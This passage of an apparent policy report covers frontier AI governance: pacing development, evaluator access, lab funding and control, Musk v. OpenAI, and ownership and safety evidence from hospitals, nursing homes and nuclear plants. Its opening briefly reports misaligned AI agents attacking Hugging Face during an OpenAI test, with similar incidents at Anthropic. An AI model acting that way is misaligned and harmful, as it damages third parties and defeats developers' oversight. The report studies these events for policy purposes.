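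The incidents of 2026 are the strongest reason to consider more than sales, because they arose while developers were training or testing models. About 95% of the agents in the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face attack ran an unreleased research model, according to Holland & Knight. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reported that Amodei admitted similar but less serious incidents had happened at Anthropic, partly because the company had not filtered out all of its faulty training environments.

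In the testing model at the start of this section, the danger begins when the system goes on sale, so a developer can always make itself safer by delaying the sale. If a system can cause harm during testing, delaying the sale does not always make the developer safer, and the developer needs safeguards in place before testing begins.

Selling AI could still have contributed indirectly, by funding larger training runs or encouraging staff to hurry their preparation. But developers would have a reason to move fast even without customers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reported. METR's researchers thought help from AI was a large part of the reason. A developer that falls behind in using AI to improve AI may find it harder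 to catch up, whether it is a company, a charity or a state.

Removing rivals would not make sellers test for long enough either. In the invented example, the seller without a close rival tests for 1.4 months, while society would want 6.0. Competition widens the gap, but most of it exists because the seller doesn't count the harm to everyone else.

### Slowing down together

If rivals are a large part of the problem, developers could agree to slow down at the same time. In June 2026, Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-funded laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026). The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think this was "a genuine call to slow down" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

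On September 12 Amodei went further in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that AI was now helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack showed what misaligned agents (ones pursuing goals their developers did not intend) could do. He thought more capable agents might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within 6 to 12 months. An extra year or two of safety research before models reached critical levels of ability could, in his view, greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

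1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators permanent access, much like that of employees, to check its training and safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Infobae reports that the evaluators would have desks, passes and company computers, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's approval. The company could remove sensitive details but not embarrassing findings. As Infobae points out, this lets outsiders watch what Anthropic does without slowing it down.

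Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also supported Amodei, but he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk's alternative would restrict sales but not the stage at which the 2026 incidents happened.

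Gan's model suggests why an agreement might achieve much more than one company's restraint. If one of the three laboratories slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, the other two cut research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the improvement a common rule would bring.

The common rule that produces the 6% risk is extreme, though, because it cuts capability research to 0.06% of computing power and delays arrival by more than four years. If the rule can delay arrival by at most 12 months, the risk is still 47%. These figures depend on Gan's assumptions, but they suggest that even an industry-wide delay of six weeks would be a small part of the delay he has in mind.

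Gan also finds that safety work alone does not end the race. If every lab spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall only to about 54%, because each lab would use part of the added safety to go faster. He therefore expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which deals with controls and audits, to leave the pace of the race unchanged.

US competition law generally bars rivals from agreeing to produce less, and a court could treat an agreement between AI companies to slow innovation the same way. Lawyers at Holland & Knight think the existing exceptions for joint research and standards give only partial protection. Companies would probably need a new exemption or a law that set the limits for them.

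The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that rules of this kind would protect Anthropic and other large companies from newcomers that can't afford to comply. It also questions the independence of the evaluators, noting that Anthropic is paying one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Government funding for evaluators would answer the objection about independence. The objection about newcomers is harder to answer, but rules that applied only to the largest training runs would spare most small companies.

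Mowshowitz reports that the laboratories have not yet given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Without that access, outsiders can't easily check whether companies follow rules such as Anthropic's new 14-day wait before it uses a frontier model to help make later models more capable. Safety work is exempt from the wait, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work.

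Verification is harder still between countries. Amodei compares a limit on AI self-improvement to the SALT agreements, under which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* replies that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one answering users' questions. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. Similarly, governments might start by limiting something they can observe, such as the number of advanced chips in a data centre, although better methods could let developers make faster progress with the same chips.

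The New Indian Express also describes a model of two rivals from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute. Depending on how far apart the rivals are, how much the winner gains and how bad a loss of control would be, the rivals behave in one of four ways:

- Both pause willingly.
- Both race.
- Both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will cheat.
- The leader pauses and the rival behind it uses the time to catch up.

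Amodei seems to assume the last of these about China, since he wants to restrict its access to chips while America slows down. In the Leuven model, the country behind stops sprinting when it starts to see a catastrophe as worse, and cutting its chip supply does not have that effect. On that view, sharing evidence from incidents with Chinese officials could matter more than Amodei allows. Export controls could still gain time, even if they didn't make China more willing to stop.

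Neither government welcomed the proposal. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. An agreement among American companies, backed by an American law, therefore looks more achievable than a global one.

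Such an agreement would have a time limit. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. A longer delay could erase that lead if Chinese developers kept working. In the invented example, the lead would allow six months of testing, but not the 14 months that slower testing would require.

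## Can a mission-driven body pay for frontier AI and keep control of it?

Whoever controls a frontier laboratory has to find the money to run it, and its funders usually gain some say over what it does. A mission-driven body that depends on one funder may be unable to use its legal powers, even if it keeps all of them.

### What frontier AI costs

OpenAI's first backers pledged $1 billion in 2015 (Murray and Andhov, 2026, *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*). Donors actually gave $130.5 million, including $38 million from Elon Musk. The nonprofit's spending fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, after the new commercial arm took over the work (WTOP, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*). In 2024, the nonprofit received $4,433 in contributions.

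| | Amount at the time | In today's money |
|---|---|---|
| Donations to OpenAI's nonprofit | $130.5 million | Under $200 million |
| Manhattan Project, to the end of 1945 | About $2 billion | About $35 billion |
| Apollo programme, 1960 to 1973 | About $26 billion | $250 billion to $330 billion, depending on the price index |
| Capital Anthropic had raised by June 30, 2026 | $141.1 billion | $141.1 billion |
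| Anthropic's commitments to buy and lease, mostly for computing | $895.4 billion | $895.4 billion |

Anthropic will pay its commitments over many years, so the last row isn't directly comparable with the cost of a finished project. But the $69.8 billion due within twelve months is about twice the cost of the Manhattan Project. It is also more than NASA's budget at its peak in 1966, which was about $60 billion in today's money.

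Customers now cover most of Anthropic's costs. In the first nine months of 2026, it had revenue of $33.2 billion and an operating loss of $1.26 billion, according to prospectus figures that Lévesque cites. Mowshowitz points out that by the end of June it had used less than $10 billion of the capital it had raised.

A mission-driven body that refused to sell would therefore have to replace the money from customers as well as from investors. Anthropic's operating costs for those nine months were about $34.5 billion. The Gates Foundation, one of the richest charities in the world, has a 2026 budget of about $9 billion, which would have covered those costs for about ten weeks.

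A laboratory without customers would need fewer computers, but the saving may be modest. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, of which only about $2 billion went on running models for users. The rest went on research and training, which a laboratory that sold nothing would still have to pay for.

A mission-driven body could also aim below the frontier. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, publishes open models for researchers, and in 2025 it won $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia. That is enough for useful science but far too little to compete at the frontier. OpenAI's Charter rejects this option because a body has to be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI turns out. If that is right, a body that wants this influence can't fund its mission with donations.

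### Taxpayers and patient investors

A government could afford a frontier laboratory. Running one at Anthropic's 2026 rate of spending would cost the United States about $46 billion a year, less than 1% of federal spending.

The difficulty is sustaining the funding. A public AI laboratory could lose its budget once the legislature's priorities changed, even if its safety work was unfinished. NASA's share of federal spending fell from more than 4% in 1966 to about 1% by 1975, and in 1970, a year after the first Moon landing, it cancelled three planned landings. Governments may also seek private money to reduce their own costs. Private partners have pledged about four-fifths of the funding for the first phase of the European Future AI Initiative, so companies could gain influence over a laboratory that states own.

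Other founders have looked for investors willing to wait for a return. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 to build safe superintelligence without selling anything first. Investors put in $1 billion that September and another $2 billion by April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion, although the company had no product.

SSI's $3 billion would have covered Anthropic's costs for less than a month in 2026. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the funding gap between SSI and its rivals is smaller than it looks, because the rivals spend much of their money on serving customers and developing products. He also said that SSI might change its plan, because superintelligence could take longer than expected and he had come to see value in letting the public experience powerful AI before superintelligence arrived.

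SSI's investors are patient, but they paid for a share of an enormous future income, so SSI has only postponed the conflict between its mission and their interests. They include Alphabet, whose cloud business also supplies SSI with chips. If SSI finished a system and decided that nobody should ever sell it, the investors would not get the return they had hoped for.

It isn't clear who could then overrule the founders. Silicon Forward's *The Great Frontier AI Reset* (2026) notes that SSI had published no detailed governance framework as of early 2026. Sutskever has a strong reputation for caring about safety, but outsiders would have to trust him without knowing what binds him or his successors.

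### How the profit cap worked and why OpenAI dropped it

OpenAI's answer in 2019 was to cap investors' returns. The first investors in its capped-profit company could earn up to 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

The nonprofit's board kept control. Only a minority of its members could own a stake in the company, and only members without a stake could vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission. Investors also agreed in writing that the company's duty to the Charter came before their returns.

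OpenAI said at the time that later investors would get lower multiples. Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties* puts Microsoft's cap at 100 times its initial investment. However, the court documents gave Microsoft's target as $92 billion on about $13 billion, which implies a multiple of about seven.

The cap made little difference to an ordinary success and an enormous difference to an extraordinary one. Suppose, as a simplification, that all investors together could receive at most *C*, that they were paid first, and that the company eventually paid out *D* in total. The nonprofit would receive *D* − *C*, or nothing if *D* was below *C*. Under the new structure it receives 26% of *D*. The old arrangement is better for the nonprofit when:

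*D* > *C*/(1 − 0.26)

If *C* were $500 billion, a figure chosen only for illustration, the two arrangements would be equal at a total payout of about $676 billion.

| Total paid out by the company | Nonprofit's share with the cap | Nonprofit's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | Nothing | $78 billion |
| $1,000 billion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $5,000 billion | $4,500 billion | $1,300 billion |

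When the nonprofit gave up the profit cap, it stood to receive more money if OpenAI was merely successful, but to lose most of the gains if AGI made the company extraordinarily rich, which was the outcome the founders had designed the cap for.

The 20% annual rise in Microsoft's target had already weakened the cap, because the target would grow about sixfold in ten years. Few companies' profits grow that quickly for that long, so the nonprofit might have waited decades for its share of the profits.

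Sam Altman explained the change to employees in May 2025, writing that the capped structure had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but no longer did when there were many good AGI companies. This is a reasonable commercial argument, because an investor who could buy uncapped shares in a rival would want a discount for accepting a cap, and OpenAI needed much more money than in 2019. But it also means that a developer can't easily keep a cap unless its rivals have one too.

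### Five days in November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft had no seat on the board. By the following Wednesday, Altman was chief executive again and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

Microsoft had three kinds of leverage that didn't depend on votes. It supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained and ran its models. Semafor reported that OpenAI had received only a fraction of Microsoft's latest $10 billion investment, and that much of the investment consisted of computing credits. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said Microsoft could continue the work even if OpenAI disappeared. On Monday he offered Altman and Greg Brockman jobs leading a new laboratory, and Microsoft then promised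 jobs to any colleagues who wanted to follow them.

Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees made their threat to leave credible. More than 700 of about 770 signed a letter saying they might go to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Many were also about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and OpenAI's collapse would probably have ended the deal.

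The directors could legally have refused. One of them, Helen Toner, reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with the mission. But the board would have kept control of the laboratory while losing most of the people who knew how to build its models. They would have continued that work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit was in charge to hold them to the mission.

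MIT Technology Review's *Make no mistake—AI is owned by Big Tech* (2023) argued that almost every AI laboratory depended on Microsoft, Amazon or Google for computing power and access to customers, and concluded that "those with the money make the rules". Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* likewise treats cloud computing and venture capital as ways for the same three companies to control firms they don't fully own.

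Employees had reasons besides money to oppose the board that week. The directors gave them almost no explanation for dismissing Altman, and many of them admired him. A board that had explained itself well, or had lined up a chief executive whom the staff respected, might have held out. Nobody can tell from the outcome how many employees signed the letter out of loyalty and how many signed to protect their shares.

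A laboratory can reduce this kind of dependence by using several suppliers. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. It will also rent up to $86 billion worth of Nvidia chips from smaller companies. No single supplier could cut off all of Anthropic's computing, the way Microsoft could have cut off OpenAI's in 2023. But Anthropic must make most of these payments even if it has no model it is willing to sell.

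### Money that came with a condition

Investors can also gain influence by attaching terms to their money. Business Standard reports that OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors in October 2024 on the condition that the funding would become debt unless the company converted within two years to a more conventional structure without profit caps.

A condition like this leaves the board's powers intact but makes it very expensive to keep the existing structure. If the nonprofit had decided that this structure served the mission better, OpenAI would have owed its investors $6.6 billion while losing billions of dollars a year. Later funders could also see that the structure was likely to change and set their terms accordingly.

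In March 2025, SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI but could reduce the total to $20 billion if the company did not restructure by the end of the year.

Investors got uncapped shares, but the settlement with California and Delaware left the nonprofit with the power to appoint directors. SoftBank still completed its investment in December 2025. This suggests that the investors cared more about income than control, or at least that they would give way on control when public officials insisted.

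That is encouraging for supporters of mission-driven control. However, the officials could insist only because OpenAI had begun as a charity.

### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

DeepMind came under a single owner in 2014, when Google bought the London laboratory for a reported £400 million. Its founders got Google to promise not to use their technology for military purposes and to set up an ethics board. They wanted a large company's money and computers without giving it unrestricted control over AGI.

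DeepMind's leaders later spent years seeking more independence from Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had proposed a separate legal structure, like those nonprofits use, so that no single company would control powerful AI. Google ended the talks, and the leaders told DeepMind's staff in April 2021.

Google already owned DeepMind and paid for it, so it didn't have to threaten anybody. In 2019 DeepMind lost £477 million and its parent wrote off a £1.1 billion loan. An independent DeepMind would have needed Google to keep paying while giving up control of the results, or another funder for a laboratory with little income of its own.

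Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. The combined lab now builds the Gemini models that Google sells. In February 2025, Google dropped a public pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Demis Hassabis, the DeepMind co-founder who had helped negotiate the original ban on military use, co-signed the announcement.

Google's ownership did help DeepMind. Google covered its losses for years without demanding a product, while OpenAI's investors have been less patient. DeepMind was also able to give away its predictions of protein structures, which researchers around the world now use. But its founders had no legal way to keep this freedom once Google wanted products.

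### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk tried to get a court to reverse OpenAI's commercial turn. He sued in federal court in August 2024 and made three main claims that reached trial in April 2026:

- **Breach of charitable trust:** Altman and Brockman had taken donations for a charity and used them to build a business.
- **Unjust enrichment:** they had made themselves rich at the charity's expense.
- **Aiding the breach:** Microsoft had knowingly helped them.

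Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, not to him (Ruwitch, 2026). He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to undo the for-profit structure. One of his experts attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's $38 million in donations, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

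Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. The Decoder (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's donations came without conditions and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026) reports that they also denied there was any binding agreement to remain purely a nonprofit.

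The trial produced evidence about why the founders gave up on a pure charity. In early 2018 Musk proposed either taking a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or folding OpenAI into Tesla, his car company, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). His co-founders refused. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person". On this account, the founders had largely accepted that they needed a company but disagreed about who would run it.

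Other evidence was less flattering to OpenAI's leaders. Brockman had written in his journal that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out, so at least one founder saw an ethical problem at the time. He also revealed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion in 2026. That is weak evidence of his motives in 2018, when nobody could have known what the stake would be worth.

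The evidence suggests that OpenAI's history is more than a case of investors corrupting a charity. The founders expected to need billions of dollars, and several of them also wanted power over the result. Musk made the shortage of money worse when he withdrew his own funding. A charity that relies on a few rich donors can lose its independence to them as easily as to investors.

### A verdict about timing

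On May 18, 2026, a nine-person jury deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. Under the filing deadlines, his claims could succeed only if the harm came after August 2021, November 2021 or August 2022, depending on the claim. OpenAI argued that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, which he said had removed the profit caps.

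Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the advisory jury's findings and dismissed the claims. Under the verdict form, jurors had to stop once they found that a claim had been filed too late, so they never considered whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust or whether Microsoft had helped it do so. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026) warns against reading the result as judicial approval of OpenAI's commercial model.

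Musk promised to appeal. A party usually can't appeal until a court has dealt with the whole case, so on May 19 he asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims she had dismissed. By mid-August she had not granted one, and he had not filed a notice of appeal. If he does appeal, he may struggle, because timing was a factual question, as Goldman (2026) notes in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit*, and the judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer. Musk's company xAI filed an appeal in the summer, but in a different case, about trade secrets.

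Musk's competition claims and OpenAI's counterclaims of harassment were still pending when the judge appointed a mediator in July, according to NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator*. Musk and xAI argue that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition by discouraging OpenAI's investors from backing rivals and by making exclusive deals for technology and computing. A ruling on those claims could affect how closely a laboratory may tie itself to a funder, but it would not decide what OpenAI owed its donors.

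Murray and Andhov think the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties. A donor may not learn what has happened until years later, and may have other reasons for suing. Musk, for example, ran a competitor by the time he sued. An attorney general doesn't have that conflict of interest, but in 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated a settlement instead of asking a court whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

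### Whether legal form changed what the companies did

If funders have most of the influence, companies should behave alike whatever their legal form. Lévesque examined this in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, which the AI Now Institute published on November 19, 2026.

Lévesque examines the legal structures of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic, then what the companies have done, and finally how someone could enforce their missions. She also draws on changes in OpenAI's structure. Because the companies' missions and technology are so similar, differences in their behaviour might come from their legal forms.

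She thinks all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" because they need vast amounts of capital, and she doubts that any has the right incentives to put humanity first when that would cost it money.

The comparison has several limits:

- Three companies are too few to separate the effect of legal form from the effects of size, leadership or history.
- Founders choose legal forms for a reason. Anthropic's founders may have set up a trust because they already cared about safety, in which case any caution could come from the founders and not the trust.
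- All three companies sell AI and compete with one another. The study can't show how a laboratory that sold nothing would behave, because none of the three is one.
- OpenAI's structure changed at the same time as its models improved and its costs rose, so changes in its conduct could have several causes.

Her conclusion that the companies resolve "any tensions" in favour of money is also too strong, because Anthropic delayed Mythos and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Both decisions could be explained as protecting the companies' reputations, and so their long-term financial interest, but no evidence could contradict her conclusion if every costly act of caution counts as good business.

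A separate review supports a weaker version of her claim. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that no company scored above a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 AI Safety Index, and that its evaluators found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier safety commitments. Two of the four are public benefit corporations, and the other two are parts of ordinary corporations. Neither legal form stopped a company from weakening its commitments, although some may have weakened theirs more than others.

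Neither organisation is neutral. The AI Now Institute campaigns against the concentration of power in a few technology companies, and the Future of Life Institute wants strict limits on AGI. AI Now doesn't accept corporate funding, so it has no obvious financial reason to favour one company, but both organisations probably didn't expect corporate promises to work well.

Agafonow and Pérez (2026) compared OpenAI's structure with an ordinary nonprofit corporation and found that the arrangements meant to stop financial backers from interfering had failed. They propose controlling specialised chips as tightly as uranium and allowing only authorised AGI laboratories to have them. Fan and Nguyen, two law professors, think a better legal form could still help. They want corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a board-level safety committee.

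### The OpenAI Foundation's fortune

OpenAI's defenders can reasonably reply that the nonprofit kept control of the company and, by letting investors in, turned donations of $130.5 million into $167 billion. The nonprofit still appoints the company's directors and is now the richest charity in the United States. It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. By the end of the year it held about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to a tax filing that the New York Times obtained and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes.

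The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. By December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to IT Home's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Its priorities include disease research and reducing the harm AI may do to jobs and mental health. It has promised $25 billion in all but has not said by when.

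These sums are small compared with the OpenAI Foundation's assets. American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets a year. The OpenAI Foundation isn't legally a private foundation, so the rule doesn't apply to it, but 5% of its assets would be more than $8 billion. It received its stake only in October 2025, though, and a charity that grew so quickly would waste money if it tried to spend at that rate immediately.

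Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP that people tend to focus on the money. He thinks it matters equally whether the product serves humanity as the founders envisioned.

The value of the appointment powers depends on who exercises them. Whitehead points out in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future* that many of the people on both boards joined after Altman's return in 2023. Directors who owe their positions to the outcome of that crisis may be slow to start another. The mission they must serve has also changed. Business Standard reports that OpenAI removed "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024.

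Nearly all of the Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI. If the Foundation blocked an important model and OpenAI's value fell by a fifth, the Foundation would lose about $33 billion on paper.

The Foundation could make itself less dependent on OpenAI's success by selling ordinary shares and investing the money elsewhere. It could apparently sell much of its economic stake and still keep the special shares that let it appoint directors. It would then have cash to support OpenAI through a long delay or to fund safety research outside the company.

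Even so, $167 billion would not make the Foundation independent of investors and customers for long. If it could sell everything at that price, it could fund a laboratory with Anthropic's 2026 costs for just over three and a half years, provided those costs stopped rising.

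## Does ownership affect safety in other dangerous industries?

Researchers who study health care and nuclear power have been able to compare deaths or malfunctions under different kinds of owner, using data from far more than three companies. Their studies test whether stronger profit motives lead owners to take more risks with other people's safety. They can't show how a laboratory that refused to sell would behave, because nearly all of the owners studied sell something.

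### Hospitals and dialysis clinics

In 2002 Canadians were debating whether to let more for-profit companies run hospitals. P. J. Devereaux of McMaster University and colleagues pooled 15 American studies covering about 38 million patients between 1982 and 1995. *Does Ownership Matter?*, a later overview of such reviews, reports that in the 14 studies of adults, patients at for-profit hospitals were 2% more likely to die than patients at private nonprofit ones (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 3.8%). If 100 of every 1,000 patients died at a nonprofit hospital, about 102 would die at a for-profit one. A single study of births found a wider gap of 9.5%.

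Two of the studies also adjusted for staffing, such as the share of nurses who were fully qualified. The extra risk at for-profit hospitals then fell from 6% to 4% in one and from 3% to 1% in the other. So part of the gap probably came from spending less on skilled staff, the kind of cost-cutting that Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model predicts.

The main weakness of the result is that patients were not randomly assigned to hospitals. Administrative records measure illness crudely, so unrecorded differences between patients could explain a gap as small as 2%. Teaching hospitals, which are mostly nonprofit, could also have skewed the comparison, but three analyses that excluded them still found 1% to 5% more deaths at for-profit hospitals. The 14 results are also not fully independent. *A Comment on the Devereaux et al. Meta-Analysis of Mortality* (Ferguson, 2002) counts only 12 studies behind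 them, and some hospitals appeared in more than one study.

Later evidence is mixed. *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* reports that 6.26% of heart-attack patients at for-profit hospitals died during their stay, compared with 6.53% at nonprofits, but that the for-profit hospitals' patients were more likely to need readmission within 30 days. In *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, 71% of nurses at for-profit hospitals reported unsafe staffing levels, compared with 54% at nonprofits.

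Dialysis studies have moved in a similar direction. An early meta-analysis of eight studies found 9% more deaths at for-profit clinics. But *Comparative mortality of hemodialysis patients at for-profit and not-for-profit dialysis facilities* found similar death rates at both types of clinic between 1998 and 2003. *Confounders of mortality and hospitalization rate calculations* found 5% fewer hospital admissions among nonprofit clinics' patients, but the gap vanished after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the care patients had received before dialysis. The sample also shrank from about 400,000 patients to 252,000 as they added these adjustments, so the loss of those patients may account for some of the change.

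This evidence weakly supports the view that nonprofits are safer. Any difference in death rates looks small, and it may have disappeared in some kinds of care.

### Nursing homes after a buyout

The clearest evidence of harm comes from comparing two kinds of for-profit owner. Private equity firms buy companies largely with borrowed money, which the purchased company must repay, and usually sell them within three to seven years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,674 American nursing homes that such firms bought in 128 deals. It compared them only with other for-profit homes, so it measures the effect of a stronger, shorter-term profit motive.

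The sample contained 4.2 million Medicare patients on short stays, about one in six of whom died in the home or within 90 days of leaving. A before-and-after comparison found that deaths rose by about 2% after a buyout, but the homes also began admitting healthier patients, which would hide some of the harm. To account for this, Gupta and colleagues used the distance between patients and homes. Patients tend to choose a home nearby, so some enter a private equity home mainly because of where they live. By this method, going to a private equity home raised the chance of death by 11%, or nearly two extra deaths per 100 patients. *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, an earlier version of the study, had estimated a 10% increase and a total of 20,150 lives lost over twelve years.

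After a buyout, nursing assistants spent 3% fewer hours per patient, and the nursing homes' interest payments more than tripled. The homes employed more registered nurses, who look after the sickest patients, and the extra deaths were mainly among lower-risk patients.

The study's main weakness is that buyers did not choose homes at random. They preferred larger homes in cities, and ones with lower ratings. Gupta and colleagues compared each home with its own past and found no sign that it was getting worse before the sale, but the result may not hold for homes that investors passed over. The distance method also assumes that people living near private equity homes don't differ from others in some unrecorded way that affects their health.

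Older comparisons of for-profit and nonprofit care homes can mislead because of how they measured deaths. *Facility ownership and mortality among older adults residing in care homes* describes an Illinois study that found 3% fewer deaths in for-profit homes. The study counted only deaths inside the home, and for-profit homes were more likely to send dying residents to hospital.

Ordinary market pressure does little to protect these patients. The average home gets 75% of its revenue from the government, which pays a set amount per day whatever the quality of care, and earlier research found that families respond weakly or not at all to published ratings. But Gupta and colleagues also cite a study in which private equity owners increased nurse availability where homes faced more competition and reduced it where they faced less.

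Fixed payments may affect safety in AI too. A nursing home with new debts has to pay interest every month, and Anthropic's computing contracts put it under similar pressure.

### Reactors that lose money when they stop

Beginning in the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent producers. Regulators had let the utilities charge enough to cover their costs plus a return on their investment. Benson (2019) explains in *Unbundling the Atom* that profit under such a system depends on how much capital a company has invested, not on how efficiently it runs its plants. The new owners had to sell electricity at the market price.

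These owners had a good financial reason to maintain their reactors, although critics expected them to cut corners. A reactor costs little to run once it is built, so every hour of operation is very profitable. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $30 more per megawatt-hour than it costs to run. It produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, so each day of shutdown costs its owner $720,000, and a month costs $21.6 million before any repairs. An owner facing that loss has more reason to replace a worn pump early than a utility had when it could pass its costs on to customers.

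Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compared nuclear reactors that utilities sold with those they kept, before and after the sales. The sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers were exposed to less radiation. Hausman concluded that safety improved even though the reactors were producing more electricity.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the unplanned shutdowns after correcting what they saw as problems with the data and methods. The improvement became much smaller and was no longer statistically significant if they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. It seems safest to conclude that the sales did no measurable harm. Even a real improvement might have had another cause. NBER's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency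 in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* notes that the industry was consolidating at the same time, and companies that run many reactors may be better at running them.

The study also compares one kind of for-profit company with another, so its findings don't cover charities. It does show that a seller's wish for revenue can favour safety, but Hausman's explanation relies on a regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant. She warns that owners have too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, since the law limits their liability, and that an owner about to close a plant might skip repairs.

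Other research supports her emphasis on the regulator. In *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, Benson (2022) found fewer reportable safety events at reactors that had gone through longer licensing reviews, although those reactors may have differed in other ways. But Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen point out in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* that safety still varies widely between companies in heavily regulated, high-risk industries.

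### How NASA came to launch Challenger

NASA, the American space agency, has no shareholders. On January 28, 1986, it launched the space shuttle Challenger after a freezing night. A joint in one of the booster rockets failed, and all seven people aboard died. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the decision to launch was flawed.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints. NASA had known since 1982 that a failed seal could destroy the shuttle and that there was no reliable backup. After a flight in 1985 damaged the seals, NASA formally restricted further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters, then waived the restriction for six flights in a row. The senior officials who approved Challenger's launch did not know about the restriction or the waivers.

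The evening before the launch, the forecast was about 26°F (−3°C). Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. George Hardy, a NASA engineering manager, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the company's advice.

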